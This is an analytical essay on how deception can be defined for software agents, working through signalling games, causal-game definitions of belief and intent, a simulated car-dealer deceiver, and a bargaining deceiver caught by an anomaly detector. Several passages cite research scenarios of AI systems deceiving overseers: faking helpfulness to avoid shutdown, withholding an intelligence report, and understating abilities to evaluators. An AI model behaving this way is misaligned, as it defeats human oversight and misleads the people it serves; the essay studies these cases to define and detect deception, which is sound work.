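A signal Y means X to the receiver if signallers usually produce Y when X is true and the receiver responds accordingly. For example, an alarm call means that a predator is near, and an animal that gives the call when there is no predator may scare its rivals away from food. To count as deception, the signal must also benefit the signaller, meaning that it helps the signaller pass on more of its genes. This condition excludes honest false alarms, which Searcy and Nowicki call errors. They regard mental states as largely irrelevant to their purpose, since a false alarm should help or harm the animals just as much whether or not any of them forms a belief.

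This is known as functional deception, misleading signalling defined by its effects on the receiver's behaviour and its benefit to the sender, without reference to beliefs. The misled robot fits this definition fairly well. It registers a blue light and approaches, which would be appropriate if the light meant food, and the signaller benefits by having one fewer competitor.

A robot that stays dark at the food is harder to classify as deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki exclude withheld signals from their definition of deception. They give the example of an animal that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat, and so doesn't break its own convention by staying silent about a small amount.

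*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) adapts the definition to AI systems and also counts withholding information as deception, because people want such systems to cooperate with them. Under this definition, a robot that hides the food by keeping its light off could be deceiving the others if they treat darkness as a sign that there is no food. An AI benefits if it gets higher reward or lower loss on its training objective, which is easier to measure than an animal's reproductive success. White lies can also count as deception, since the receiver doesn't have to be worse off.

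Kenton and colleagues had human receivers in mind, but their conditions apply equally well to software. The phrase-matching program detects "nearly gone" and pays $120, which benefits the seller and would make sense if stock were low. The program therefore counts as deceived, even though on almost any account of belief it has no false belief about the stock.

### Signals that change probabilities

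The philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception more mathematically in his 2010 book *Signals*. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends such signals and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms wanted the account to cover even bacteria, so these probabilities need not be anyone's degrees of belief.

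In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis test the definition on one of Skyrms's games, which they illustrate with an imaginary species. A female is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, and the male must choose where to mate without knowing which type he has met. Each pair of payoffs lists the female's first.

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
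|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one. When the male receives the shared signal, the probabilities that the female is terrestrial or amphibious each rise from ⅓ to ½, and the probability that she is aquatic falls from ⅓ to 0. The beach is now worth 8 to him and the other places 5 each, so he chooses the beach.

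If the female is amphibious, she has deceived the male by Skyrms's definition. The signal has raised the probability of the false state that she is terrestrial from ⅓ to ½. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10.

Fallis and Lewis agree that deception is misleading signalling that benefits the sender, but they think Skyrms counts too much as misleading. Here the signal amounts to "I am terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, and it has also raised the probability of her actual type from ⅓ to ½. If one adds up the squared errors in the three probabilities, the total falls from 0.67 to 0.5, so the male is closer to the truth than before. As Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, puts the objection, such a receiver is merely less well informed than he could have been. (The signal does cost the male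 something in this encounter, because without it he would have chosen the water and got 10. But across all three types it raises his average payoff from 6.7 to 8.7.)

A blue light in an empty part of the arena is a better example of a misleading signal. As long as blue light appears near food more often than chance, this light makes the wrong direction to food more probable and the right one less probable. These probabilities describe how often lights and food occur together in the arena, so the light can carry misinformation even if the robot has no beliefs about food.

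But if the lights lost all connection with food, they would no longer change the probability that food was nearby, so none could be misleading in this sense, even if many robots kept following them. Mimicry raises a similar puzzle. A receiver that meets a mimic seems to learn only that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic, which is true, so it is unclear how the signal misleads. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis try to solve this puzzle with a new account of what signals mean.

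### What is lost and gained by dropping belief

A definition based on effects puts very different kinds of deceiver together. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, separate them using levels of deception that Mitchell proposed for animals:

- Passive deception: a stick insect looks like a twig and cannot stop doing so.
- Conditioned deception: an opossum plays dead when threatened, or a dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Mitchell separated innate responses from learned ones, but Smith and colleagues merge them because the distinction is unclear for AI.
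- Complex or tactical deception: a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think.

One can test whether the dog's trick is tactical by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. The signalling robots belong at the conditioned level, because their lights respond to their sensors but their controllers do not model what other robots think. The functional definition covers all three levels, including camouflage. That is a drawback for Smith and colleagues, who want to detect AI systems that deliberately mislead their developers. They warn that a detector for tactical deception might miss the simpler kinds, and vice versa.

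The levels classify deceivers, and a simple deceiver can have a more sophisticated target. One example of passive deception is an image generator trained to fool a second network that judges whether pictures are real. When the generator succeeds, the second network's output about the picture is wrong. The second network therefore does better on the first two questions than the robot does, although the generator is only at the same level as a stick insect.

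A definition of deception can also drop the deceiver's intention but still require an effect on the target's beliefs. According to *Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, a person deceives if the function of her behaviour is to cause a false belief or a less accurate credence, whether or not she intends this. If the belief requirement also applied to robots, the robot that followed the light would not count as deceived.

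Leaving out the target's belief also hides a practical difference in how targets can be protected. The purchasing program that keeps a credence needs only better information, but the robot, like the phrase-matcher, needs a new policy, which the robots gradually acquired through selection.

The functional definition makes it possible to study misleading signals without a theory of the target's mind. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) also starts from a functional definition, because attributing beliefs and intentions to artificial agents is contentious. In the arena, researchers can record where each robot lit up, which robots approached and how many points they earned. They can then disable the lights and measure how much the signals reduced the colony's score. A rule for software markets could work the same way, and it would cover the $20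 that the phrase-matcher lost.

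## The misled attacker in a structural causal game

A definition of deception can require a false belief and avoid most disputes about minds if it also defines belief by behaviour. Ward and colleagues took this approach in 2023, a year after publishing their purely functional definition. On their account, a target believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. They apply this definition to a small war game in which one agent must decide whether to attack another without knowing the other's strength.

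### How the graph works

The war game is a structural causal game, a graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs for several agents. Such games are used to work out what each agent would have done if things had been different. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduced the framework.

Circles in the graph stand for chance variables, which are facts that no agent chooses. Squares stand for decisions, and diamonds stand for utilities, the payoffs the agents try to maximise. A solid arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before it chooses.

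The graph comes with the probability of each chance event and the payoff for each outcome, but not the probabilities of the decisions, which depend on the agents' policies. Each agent picks the policy with the highest average payoff against the other's policy. If neither can do better by changing its own policy alone, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

In the war game, the only chance variable is the signaller's type, which is either strong or weak. A dotted arrow runs from the type to the signaller's decision because the signaller knows its own strength. Another runs from the signaller's decision to the target's because the target sees whether the signaller defends or retreats. No arrow runs from the type to the target's decision, so the target has to judge the signaller's strength from what it does.

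### Why always defending pays

The signaller is strong with probability 0.9. It gains 2 if the target doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and nothing otherwise. Each pair of payoffs lists the signaller's first.

| Signaller | Target attacks | Target holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
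| Strong, retreats | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Weak, defends | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Ward and colleagues give the payoffs but not the averages, so the arithmetic that follows is this report's own.

Suppose the signaller is honest, defending when strong and retreating when weak. The target then does best to attack only when it sees a retreat. A strong signaller gets 3 and a weak one gets 1, so the signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The target is right every time and gets 1.

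If the signaller always defends, the target can no longer tell the types apart. Attacking would get it 0.1 on average and holding back gets it 0.9, so it holds back, and its average falls to 0.9. A strong signaller still gets 3, but a weak one now gets 2, so the signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.

These policies form a Nash equilibrium if the target would attack anyone who retreated. A weak signaller that retreated would get 1 instead of 2, and a strong one would get 0 instead of 3. Honesty isn't stable, because a weak signaller can always gain 1 by defending against a target that trusts defenders. The trick works only while weak signallers are in the minority, because if more than half of all signallers were weak, the target would do better to attack the defenders.

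### The three conditions for deception

To find out what the target believes, Ward and colleagues use a counterfactual observation, which shows what an agent would do if it could see a fact that is hidden from it. They add a dotted arrow to the graph from the signaller's type to the target's decision. A target that could see the type would attack weak signallers and spare strong ones.

In the actual game, the target always holds back, as it would if it knew that the signaller was strong. If it knew that the signaller was weak, it would attack. The target therefore believes, under the definition, that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

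A false belief is only part of deception. Under the full definition, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the effect were going to happen anyway. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this test to the war game by fixing the target's policy so that the target never attacks. The signaller would then get 3 by being honest, whatever its type, more than the 2.9 it gets by always defending, so it would switch to honesty. Its reason for always defending was therefore to prevent an attack.

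The signaller also meets the last condition. It defends whether it is strong or weak. Because its behaviour doesn't respond to the proposition that it is strong, it doesn't count as believing that proposition. A weak signaller that defends has therefore deceived the target about its strength.

Ward and colleagues use two further cases to check that honest mistakes don't count as deception. In one, a submarine sends another the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine forms a false belief about where the mines are. The sender didn't intend that belief, so this isn't deception. In the other, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate makes a mistake and tells a player that the ball was in. The umpire intends the player to believe this but believes it too, so this isn't deception either.

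The submarine and the player are as wrong as if someone had deceived them. Whether software can be deceived therefore depends mainly on the belief condition, and applying that condition to the war game gives a surprising result.

### Acceptance against credence

When every signaller defends, the target learns nothing about a signaller's strength from seeing it defend. The target's credence that the signaller is strong was 0.9, and by Bayes' rule it stays at (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9. This credence is well calibrated, since about 900 of every 1,000 signallers will be strong. The target can know that the other 100 are weak and still choose not to attack, because not attacking has the higher expected utility. It nevertheless counts as having a false belief in each of those 100 games.

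Ward and colleagues equate belief with acceptance, which means acting as though certain. Philosophers usually distinguish the two. Someone who treats a gun as loaded until she has checked it accepts that it is loaded, even if she thinks it very probably isn't. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence one another's behaviour. That fits the weak signaller, which only needs the target to hold back and gains nothing more if the target's credence rises from 0.9 to 1.

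The definition has a problem because what an agent accepts depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. The purchasing program buys now whenever its credence that the part will sell out is above 0.4. At 0.45 it buys, as it would if it knew that the part would sell out, and it would wait if it knew that the part would not. By the definition, it believes that the part will sell out, although it rates this as less likely than not.

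In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid this result by representing the agent's beliefs as a separate causal model, with credences, which can differ from the true model of the world. An honest answer is then the value that is most probable under the agent's model. The purchasing program, whose credence that the part will sell out is 0.45, would honestly answer no if asked whether the part will sell out.

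A game in the 2022 paper by Ward and colleagues is nearly as awkward for acceptance. An AI is equally likely to share a human's preferences or not, and it always behaves helpfully so that the human won't shut it down. The human never does. But the AI behaves the same way in both cases, so the human's credence that it shares their preferences stays at 0.5, and the human would do equally well by always shutting it down. The human therefore accepts that the AI shares their preferences while thinking it equally likely that it doesn't.

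The war game hardly looks like deception if we consider only the target's credences. On Skyrms's account, a misleading signal has to change a probability, and seeing the signaller defend changes none. If fog hid the signaller completely, the target would have the same credence and would still hold back. The target has lost the information that an honest signaller would have given it, which would have moved its credence to 1 or 0. Mahon would call this keeping the target in the dark. Carson's definition covers keeping someone in a false belief they would otherwise have lost, but it applies here only if the target's credence of 0.9 was a false belief to begin with.

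The 2022 paper's definition goes further because it explicitly includes withholding information. In another of the paper's games, an AI decides whether a human commander will see an intelligence report about a possible nuclear attack. The AI hasn't read the report and only wants to prevent a launch. If an attack is less likely than not, the human won't launch without further news, so the AI withholds the report. Under this definition, the AI then has an incentive to deceive the human about something it doesn't know itself. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a definition based on honesty could exclude such cases.

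A second game from Sahbane and colleagues is a better example of deception, because the target's credence moves away from the truth. A number is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The signaller sees the number and sends a report, which the target reads before betting on the number. One time in ten, the signaller earns more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2), and it can then report that number instead of the true one. The target still does best by betting on the reported number.

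Suppose the true number is 0 and the signaller reports 1. The target's credence in 1 rises from ⅓ to 0.9, and its credence in 0 falls from ⅓ to 0.1. It bets on 1 and loses. The target is still well calibrated over many games, but in this one the signal made its credences less accurate and led it to bet wrongly, so acceptance and credence both support calling it deceived.

### A target with the wrong picture of the game

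The war game's target can be wrong about the signaller's type, but not about how often signallers are weak or how they behave. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) explain that the influence diagrams for such games assume that all agents start with the same correct beliefs about the world and one another. They extend the diagrams to give each agent its own model of the game, which may be mistaken.

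In one example, a human is testing whether an AI reports its abilities truthfully and can see those abilities directly. The AI mistakenly believes that the human is testing for dangerous abilities and can see only its report, so it always claims that its abilities are low. When they are high, the human sees that the report is false and refuses to deploy the AI. The AI is wrong about the game itself. If the human had deliberately caused this false belief, the case for saying that the human deceived the AI would be much stronger than the case for saying that the defending signaller deceived the attacker.

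The war game's target could make a similar error by wrongly thinking that signallers are always honest. When it sees a signaller defend, its credence that the signaller is strong rises to 1, and it does not attack. The calibrated target does not attack either, so by the behavioural definition both targets believe that the signaller is strong.

The two targets would behave differently if the payoffs changed. Suppose attacking a weak signaller paid 10 instead of 1, and signallers went on defending as before. The calibrated target would attack, because 0.1 × 10 = 1 is more than 0.9. The trusting target would still hold back, since it sees no chance that the signaller is weak. When the signaller is weak, the trusting target has a false belief on any reasonable account, while the calibrated target, if it holds back under the original payoffs, has only lost a bet. Varying the payoffs can therefore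 reveal something about a program's credences even if nobody can read its code.

### Agents whose behaviour does not respond

The definition also has a strange result for the signaller. A signaller that always defends doesn't count as believing that it is weak when it is weak, or strong when it is strong, although it has seen its own type. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates the definition and explains that if an agent responds the same way whether a proposition is true or false, nobody can identify its belief about that proposition from its behaviour. Ward and colleagues list this as a limit of their approach and add that it may also apply to intentions.

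The test for intention supplies some of the missing evidence about the signaller. If the target never attacked, the signaller would defend when strong and retreat when weak, which it could do only by using information about its type. The signaller already had that information, but its actions didn't depend on it when it always defended.

A target can hide its beliefs in the same way. Suppose the purchasing program's owner orders it to buy the part today whatever happens. A false message about low stock still raises *c* from 0.1 to 0.8, but the program would have bought the part anyway. By the behavioural definition, it has no belief about the stock, so the seller hasn't deceived it. That seems wrong if the program later passes its estimate to another buyer, who overpays. The definition could handle this by counting the later message as one of the program's decisions, but whether the program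 has a belief would then depend on how much of its behaviour the graph includes.

### Whether the counterfactual means retraining

In game theory, players can pick a new policy as soon as the game changes, but most deployed programs can't. Suppose the target's whole policy is a table with two rows: hold back if the signaller defends, and attack if it retreats. If someone tells this program that the signaller is weak, the table has no row for that information, so the program still holds back when the signaller defends. Someone would have to retrain or rewrite the program to make it attack weak signallers that defend.

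"Would have acted differently had it known" can be read in two ways. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes changes made before the agents choose their policies from changes made afterwards, to which the agents can't adapt. If the new observation is added before the choice of policy, the two-row program believes that the signaller is strong, because training with that observation would have produced a program that used it. If the observation is added afterwards, the program has no belief about the signaller's strength.

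The 2022 paper follows the first reading, since it uses the target's best policy in the changed graph. Sahbane and colleagues also define belief by how an agent would adapt. They take their notion of an agent from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

Kenton and colleagues apply this to a thermostat. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with its design process. Similarly, most programs trained by reward would pursue a different policy only if someone trained them again, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished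 policy.

That may be a sensible way to find out what a system is for, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a false message deceived a particular program. On the retraining reading, the phrase-matching program has a false belief about the stock, because a designer who could have given it the true stock level would have made it wait. The robot that follows a blue light away from food probably has one too, since robots that evolved with a sensor for the food's location would have gone to the food. By the same reasoning, a door lock believes that a burglar with a copied key is the owner, because its maker would have used a reliable check on who was holding the key. On this reading, nearly any device that fails to serve its purpose for lack of information has a false belief.

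The deployed reading gives more useful answers. On this reading, the question is whether the program that received the message could have used the truth. Starace and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they say that one can test an algorithm's belief by changing its inputs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The purchasing program with a credence passes, while the phrase-matcher and the two-row target fail.

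The test should present the truth in a form the program can already read. For example, a buying program that takes stock counts as numbers shouldn't fail the test because it ignored a sentence in French. Language models can read almost any fact as text, so they rarely need retraining for the test, but their results are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to change a model's belief may instead lead it to role-play or give it an incentive to mislead.

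Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, so adaptation is part of the definition. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. It learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows no wind. If the AI is capable enough, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is. An AI that can do this while deployed would pass the test for belief under either interpretation.

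The test is meant to isolate the target's belief, so the signaller's policy should stay the same when the observation is added. If a weak signaller knew that the target could see its type, it would expect an attack whatever it did, so it would retreat and get 1 instead of 0. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) allows the policy to stay fixed by having each agent decide based on the changes it can see. In the war game, the target attacks a weak signaller whether or not the signaller knows about the observation, so the test gives the same result.

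### Why a signaller cannot profit from lying about what the target sees

The 2022 paper by Ward and colleagues includes a proof that no agent has an incentive to signal a variable to a target that already observes it. The proof is short, but it depends on their definitions. A signaller has an incentive to influence the target's decision if switching from its best policy to some worse one would change what the target does, once the target has made its best response. It has an incentive to signal a variable if two things are true:

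1. In the game as it stands, it has an incentive to influence the target's decision.
2. If the target could observe the variable, it would have no such incentive at any equilibrium.

The war game satisfies both. When the signaller always defends, the target never attacks, but if the signaller were honest, the target would attack one time in ten. If the target could see the signaller's type, it would attack weak signallers whatever they did, so the signaller would have no influence on its decision.

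Now suppose the target already observes the variable. Adding an arrow to show this doesn't change the graph, so both conditions apply to the same game. The signaller would need both to have and to lack an incentive to influence the target in that game. This is impossible, so the signaller has no incentive to signal. An incentive to deceive requires an incentive to signal, so it can't have an incentive to deceive the target about the variable either.

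A similar argument works for the later definition of belief. Starace and colleagues note that, under this definition, an agent has no false beliefs about what it directly observes. If the target sees that the signaller is weak, it already acts as it would if it knew this. To believe that the signaller was strong, it would have to act differently from how it would if it knew the signaller was weak, so it cannot hold that belief.

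Ward and colleagues also prove that a target does best when the signaller is truthful, provided that the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. Part of the reason is that extra information can't hurt a target while the other agents' policies stay the same, because the target can ignore it. The war game meets this condition, so the target gets an average payoff of 1, the most it can get, when the signaller is honest.

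Both results suggest that the best protection for a purchasing program is to let it observe the stock directly. But a program usually observes a reading rather than the fact behind it. Friedl and colleagues assume that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and their weather AI is right that the jammed gauge shows no wind, though it may be wrong about the wind. Likewise, a purchasing program observes the number in a stock feed, so a seller who can write to the feed can still deceive it about the stock, even though the program is right about the number. The program is safe only if the seller can't change the reading.

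## Agents that store their beliefs explicitly

With behavioural tests, researchers infer what a target believes from what it would do under other conditions. This seems unnecessary for some programs, because they keep their beliefs in a list that anyone with access can read. If the list says that a car is safe when its brakes don't work, a reader can point to the false entry. Sarkadi argues in *Deception* that researchers studying deception have to look inside the deceiver and the target in this way, since behaviour alone reveals little about hidden goals.

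### Belief-desire-intention agents

A belief-desire-intention agent has a store of beliefs, a set of goals and a library of plans that its programmer wrote in advance. Its intentions are the plans it has started to carry out. AgentSpeak is a programming language for such agents. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives exact rules for how a message changes an AgentSpeak agent.

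Each belief is a short formula, such as concert(A, V), which means that artist A is playing at venue V. A tag records where the formula came from: the agent's own perception, the agent itself, or another agent. Suppose an agent called J sends a "tell" message announcing a concert. The receiving agent then goes through five steps:

1. It checks whether to accept this kind of message from J, using a test that its programmer supplied.
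2. If the message passes, it adds the formula to its store with J's name as the tag, and records the addition as an event.
3. It looks for plans that this event can trigger, such as a plan to book tickets.
4. It checks each plan's conditions against the store. The booking plan applies only if the agent likes the artist.
5. It picks one of the remaining plans and starts carrying it out.

If J made up the concert, the agent phones a venue for tickets that don't exist. It would not have called if it had the same entry but didn't like the artist. The entry therefore combines with the agent's tastes to produce action, much as a functionalist expects a belief to do.

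An entry tagged with its source, such as "concert, according to J", could be a false belief about a concert or a true record of what J said. Which it is depends on how the agent's plans use the tag. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a rescue plan that applies only if the agent has itself seen someone drowning. A passer-by's false report would be stored but would not trigger this plan. If all the agent's plans were like that, the entry would work as a correct record of what the passer-by said. But an agent treats the report as fact when it acts on a plan that applies regardless of the tag.

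Earlier standards for messages between agents defined "tell" by the mental states of the sender and the receiver. Nobody could check whether a given program met these standards, because there is no general way to attribute beliefs to software. AgentSpeak avoids this problem by defining an agent's beliefs as whatever its store contains or implies.

### A car dealer that simulates its customer

In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) use an extended version of AgentSpeak to model one software agent deceiving another. The deceiver, Donald, is a car dealer, and the target, Ivan, is a possible buyer. Donald believes that a certain BMW is unsafe and not worth buying, but wants Ivan to believe that it should buy the car.

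Ivan has a rule that it should buy a car if the car is safe. It doesn't know whether the BMW is safe, but it believes that Donald knows, so it asks Donald.

Donald has a copy of Ivan's rule and uses it to simulate how Ivan would respond to each possible answer. If Donald says that the car is unsafe, the simulated Ivan draws no conclusion about buying. If Donald says that the car is safe, the simulated Ivan stores this as a belief, applies the rule and concludes that it should buy the car, which is the result Donald wants.

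Before answering, Donald estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers: Ivan's trust in it, its own skill at reading that trust, and its confidence in its model of Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues set each of these to 0.8 by hand, which gives an estimate of 0.51. Donald has a "reckless" profile and will try to deceive whenever the estimate is at least 0.25, so it answers that the car is safe. A "cautious" Donald would tell the truth, because it would need an estimate of at least 0.75 to try deception.

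Ivan has a "sceptical" profile, which means it believes an answer only if its trust in the agent giving it is at least 0.75. Its trust in Donald is 0.8, so it believes Donald's answer.

| Ivan's store | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If a car is safe, buy it | Unchanged |
| Is the BMW safe? | No entry | Yes (source: Donald) |
| Should Ivan buy the BMW? | No entry | Yes |

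Ivan now has two false entries. Donald's message supplied the first, and Ivan derived the second from it. This fits Mahon's condition that the target must form its belief from evidence.

Donald could also deceive Ivan with a true message. If Ivan's rule were that any car with new tyres is safe, Donald could truthfully report that the BMW has new tyres, and Ivan would wrongly conclude that it is safe.

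### A buyer that believes the opposite

The most surprising result is that a buyer that distrusts the dealer can form a false belief when the dealer tells the truth. Suppose Ivan's trust is only 0.4 and Donald is cautious. Donald's estimate of success falls to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26, so it gives up on deceiving Ivan and admits that the car is unsafe. Ivan doesn't trust the answer, stores the belief that the car is safe, and concludes that it should buy the BMW.

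Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", although their definition of deception requires an intention to mislead. Under the traditional definition, Donald has not deceived Ivan, because Donald answered honestly and expected Ivan to believe the answer. Ivan still stores a false belief, as in the first case.

They conclude that scepticism can harm a target, but the harm comes from an unusual kind of scepticism, in which the target believes the opposite of whatever an untrusted source says. Under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, an agent discards a message that fails its acceptance test. Ivan would then still not know whether the car was safe, and he would have no reason to buy it.

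A dealer that knew about Ivan's habit could exploit it by telling the truth, and Sarkadi counts this as deception. Donald in the 2019 model can't plan this, because its simulated Ivan always believes what it hears.

### Beliefs about what kind of opponent one faces

Ivan's entries are either present or absent. Other agents store a credence for each kind of opponent they might be facing, and update these credences as the opponent acts. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies how a more sophisticated opponent can mislead such an agent.

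The main example is a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, which must be a multiple of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as offered. If it refuses, neither gets anything.

The receiver, which is the target, considers three types of sender. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability. The other two are threshold senders, which start with low offers. One tries to keep at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. Refusing a threshold sender's low offers can push it to offer more, but refusing a random sender has no such effect, so the receiver should accept any offer from it.

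After each offer, the receiver updates its credences by Bayes' rule:

P(type | offer) = P(offer | type) × P(type) / Σ P(offer | type′) × P(type′)

The sum runs over all three types. A threshold sender values an offer *a* at 1 − *a* − ψ, where ψ is its threshold, and chooses each offer with a probability proportional to e raised to ten times that value. Each extra 0.1 it gives away therefore divides an offer's probability by about 2.7. The threshold lowers the value of every offer equally, so it does not affect the first offer.

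Suppose the receiver starts with equal credences and the first offer is 0.5.

| Type of sender | Credence before | Probability of offering 0.5 | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.333 | 0.0909 | 0.914 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.0043 | 0.043 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0043 | 0.043 |

One generous offer has almost convinced the receiver that the sender is random.

### Exploiting a limited depth of reasoning

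The deceiver in this game also has a threshold, but it simulates the receiver to predict how the receiver will update. So it opens with a fairly high offer and then cuts its offers sharply.

Suppose the deceiver lowers its offer to 0.2 in the second round. A random sender would make this offer with a probability of 0.091. A threshold sender would make it with a probability of 0.086 if it chooses by the same rule as before, from offers no higher than the one the receiver just accepted. These probabilities are so close that the receiver's credence that the sender is random stays at about 0.92. The deceiver can offer 0.2 in every remaining round, and as long as the receiver keeps accepting, that credence never falls below 0.91. If the deceiver had opened with 0.2, the credence would have been only 0.35 after the first round, and the receiver would have had good reason to refuse. By giving up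 an extra 0.3 in the first round, the deceiver can keep 0.8 in each of the other eleven.

The receiver can't detect the deception because its list of possible sender types doesn't include one that simulates the receiver. Alon and colleagues rank agents by how many layers of other minds they model. The simple senders model nobody, the receiver models simple senders, and the deceiver models the receiver. Each agent can represent only opponents ranked below it. To represent the deceiver, the receiver would need to model an agent that models the receiver.

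Deeper reasoning about an opponent helps an agent only until it meets an opponent that reasons more deeply. In a second game, one player chooses the row of a payoff table and the other chooses the column, but the column player doesn't know which of two tables applies. One column loses it nothing and another loses it 4 points, and these two columns are swapped between the tables. A row player that knows the table starts with the row that a simple player would choose if the other table applied. Half of all row players don't know the table and choose at random, so this move raises the column player's credence in the wrong table from 0.5 to only about 0.75, but that is enough to make the column that loses 4 points look like the better choice. A column player with one more layer of reasoning than the row player recognises the bluff and picks a third column, which earns it 2 points a round. The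 row player mistakes this choice for random noise because it still believes that it has fooled its opponent.

### Measuring the false belief

Alon and colleagues say that a policy installs a false belief if, throughout some set of rounds, the victim finds a wrong type at least as probable as the true one:

P(θ* | *h*) ≥ P(θ† | *h*)

Here θ† is the deceiver's true type, θ* is some other type, and *h* is the history of play so far.

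This works well in the game with two tables, where the column player's credence in the true table can be too low. It works less well in the bargaining game, because the deceiver's true type is not on the receiver's list. The receiver's credence in that type is zero before the first offer, so the condition holds whatever the deceiver does. Alon and colleagues instead compare the receiver's credence in a random sender with its credence in a threshold sender. This is a sensible substitute, because a receiver that took the deceiver for a threshold sender would be right about what the deceiver wants and wrong only about how cleverly the deceiver pursues it.

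The measure also does not account for whether a credence has risen or fallen. If an agent's credence in the true type rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while its credence in a wrong type is 0.6, the condition still holds even though the agent has moved closer to the truth. Blaming the deceiver also requires considering what the agent would have believed without the misleading actions.

A second measure compares the receiver's earnings with what it expected. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver offered 0.2 gets about 0.3 less than expected in that round. In the simulations, the deceiver kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its threshold. An honest random sender can also leave the receiver short by chance, but rarely for eleven rounds in a row.

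Alon and colleagues use such shortfalls to protect the receiver. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with one another, so it can favor a type that fits the evidence poorly. Alon and colleagues add a detector that checks the receiver's total earnings and whether the offers look typical of each type. One version compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a file-compression program. Eleven offers of 0.2 in a row compress far better than a random sequence normally would. If no type fits, the receiver refuses every further offer.

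This reduced the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The deceiver still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and pay more. Strict settings also made the receiver turn against senders that really were random.

The detector tells the receiver that something is wrong with its beliefs without telling it what is true.

### Whether an entry called a belief is one

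A sceptic can object that these entries are beliefs in name only, because a programmer typed the word "safe" and could have typed anything else. Searle would add that the symbols mean something only to the people who use the program.

One way to test the objection is to replace "safe" with "p17" and "buy" with "p18" throughout Ivan's program and Donald's. Ivan still reaches the same conclusion by the same steps, so the sceptic is right that the words are no evidence of belief. But the entry still does everything it did before, so a functionalist can look for its meaning in what it does.

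Ivan uses p17 only to conclude p18, so p17 could just as well mean that the car is cheap or red. To be about safety, p17 would need more connections, such as a brake test that could add or remove it and a plan that kept Ivan from driving a car unless p17 was stored. Dennett's improved thermostat came to be about the heat in one room by gaining connections in the same way.

The receiver in the bargaining game does better. If someone renames its "random" hypothesis "type 3", the hypothesis still predicts that all eleven offers are equally likely, and it still leads the receiver to accept low ones. That prediction and its effect on the receiver's choices determine most of what the hypothesis means. Given that meaning, the hypothesis is false of the deceiver, whose offers follow a plan and would change after refusals.

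When an entry's label doesn't match its role in the agent's plans, the role is the better guide to what the agent believes. Suppose a purchasing agent has an entry called "stock_low", but every plan that reads it makes the agent wait for a lower price, as a buyer would if there were plenty of stock. The entry then works as a belief that stock is high.

Storing entries labelled "beliefs" isn't enough for a program to have beliefs, either. Someone could write the phrase-matching program in AgentSpeak, with a "stock_low" entry that only the words "nearly gone" can add and only one plan reads. That entry would work the same way as the earlier flag.

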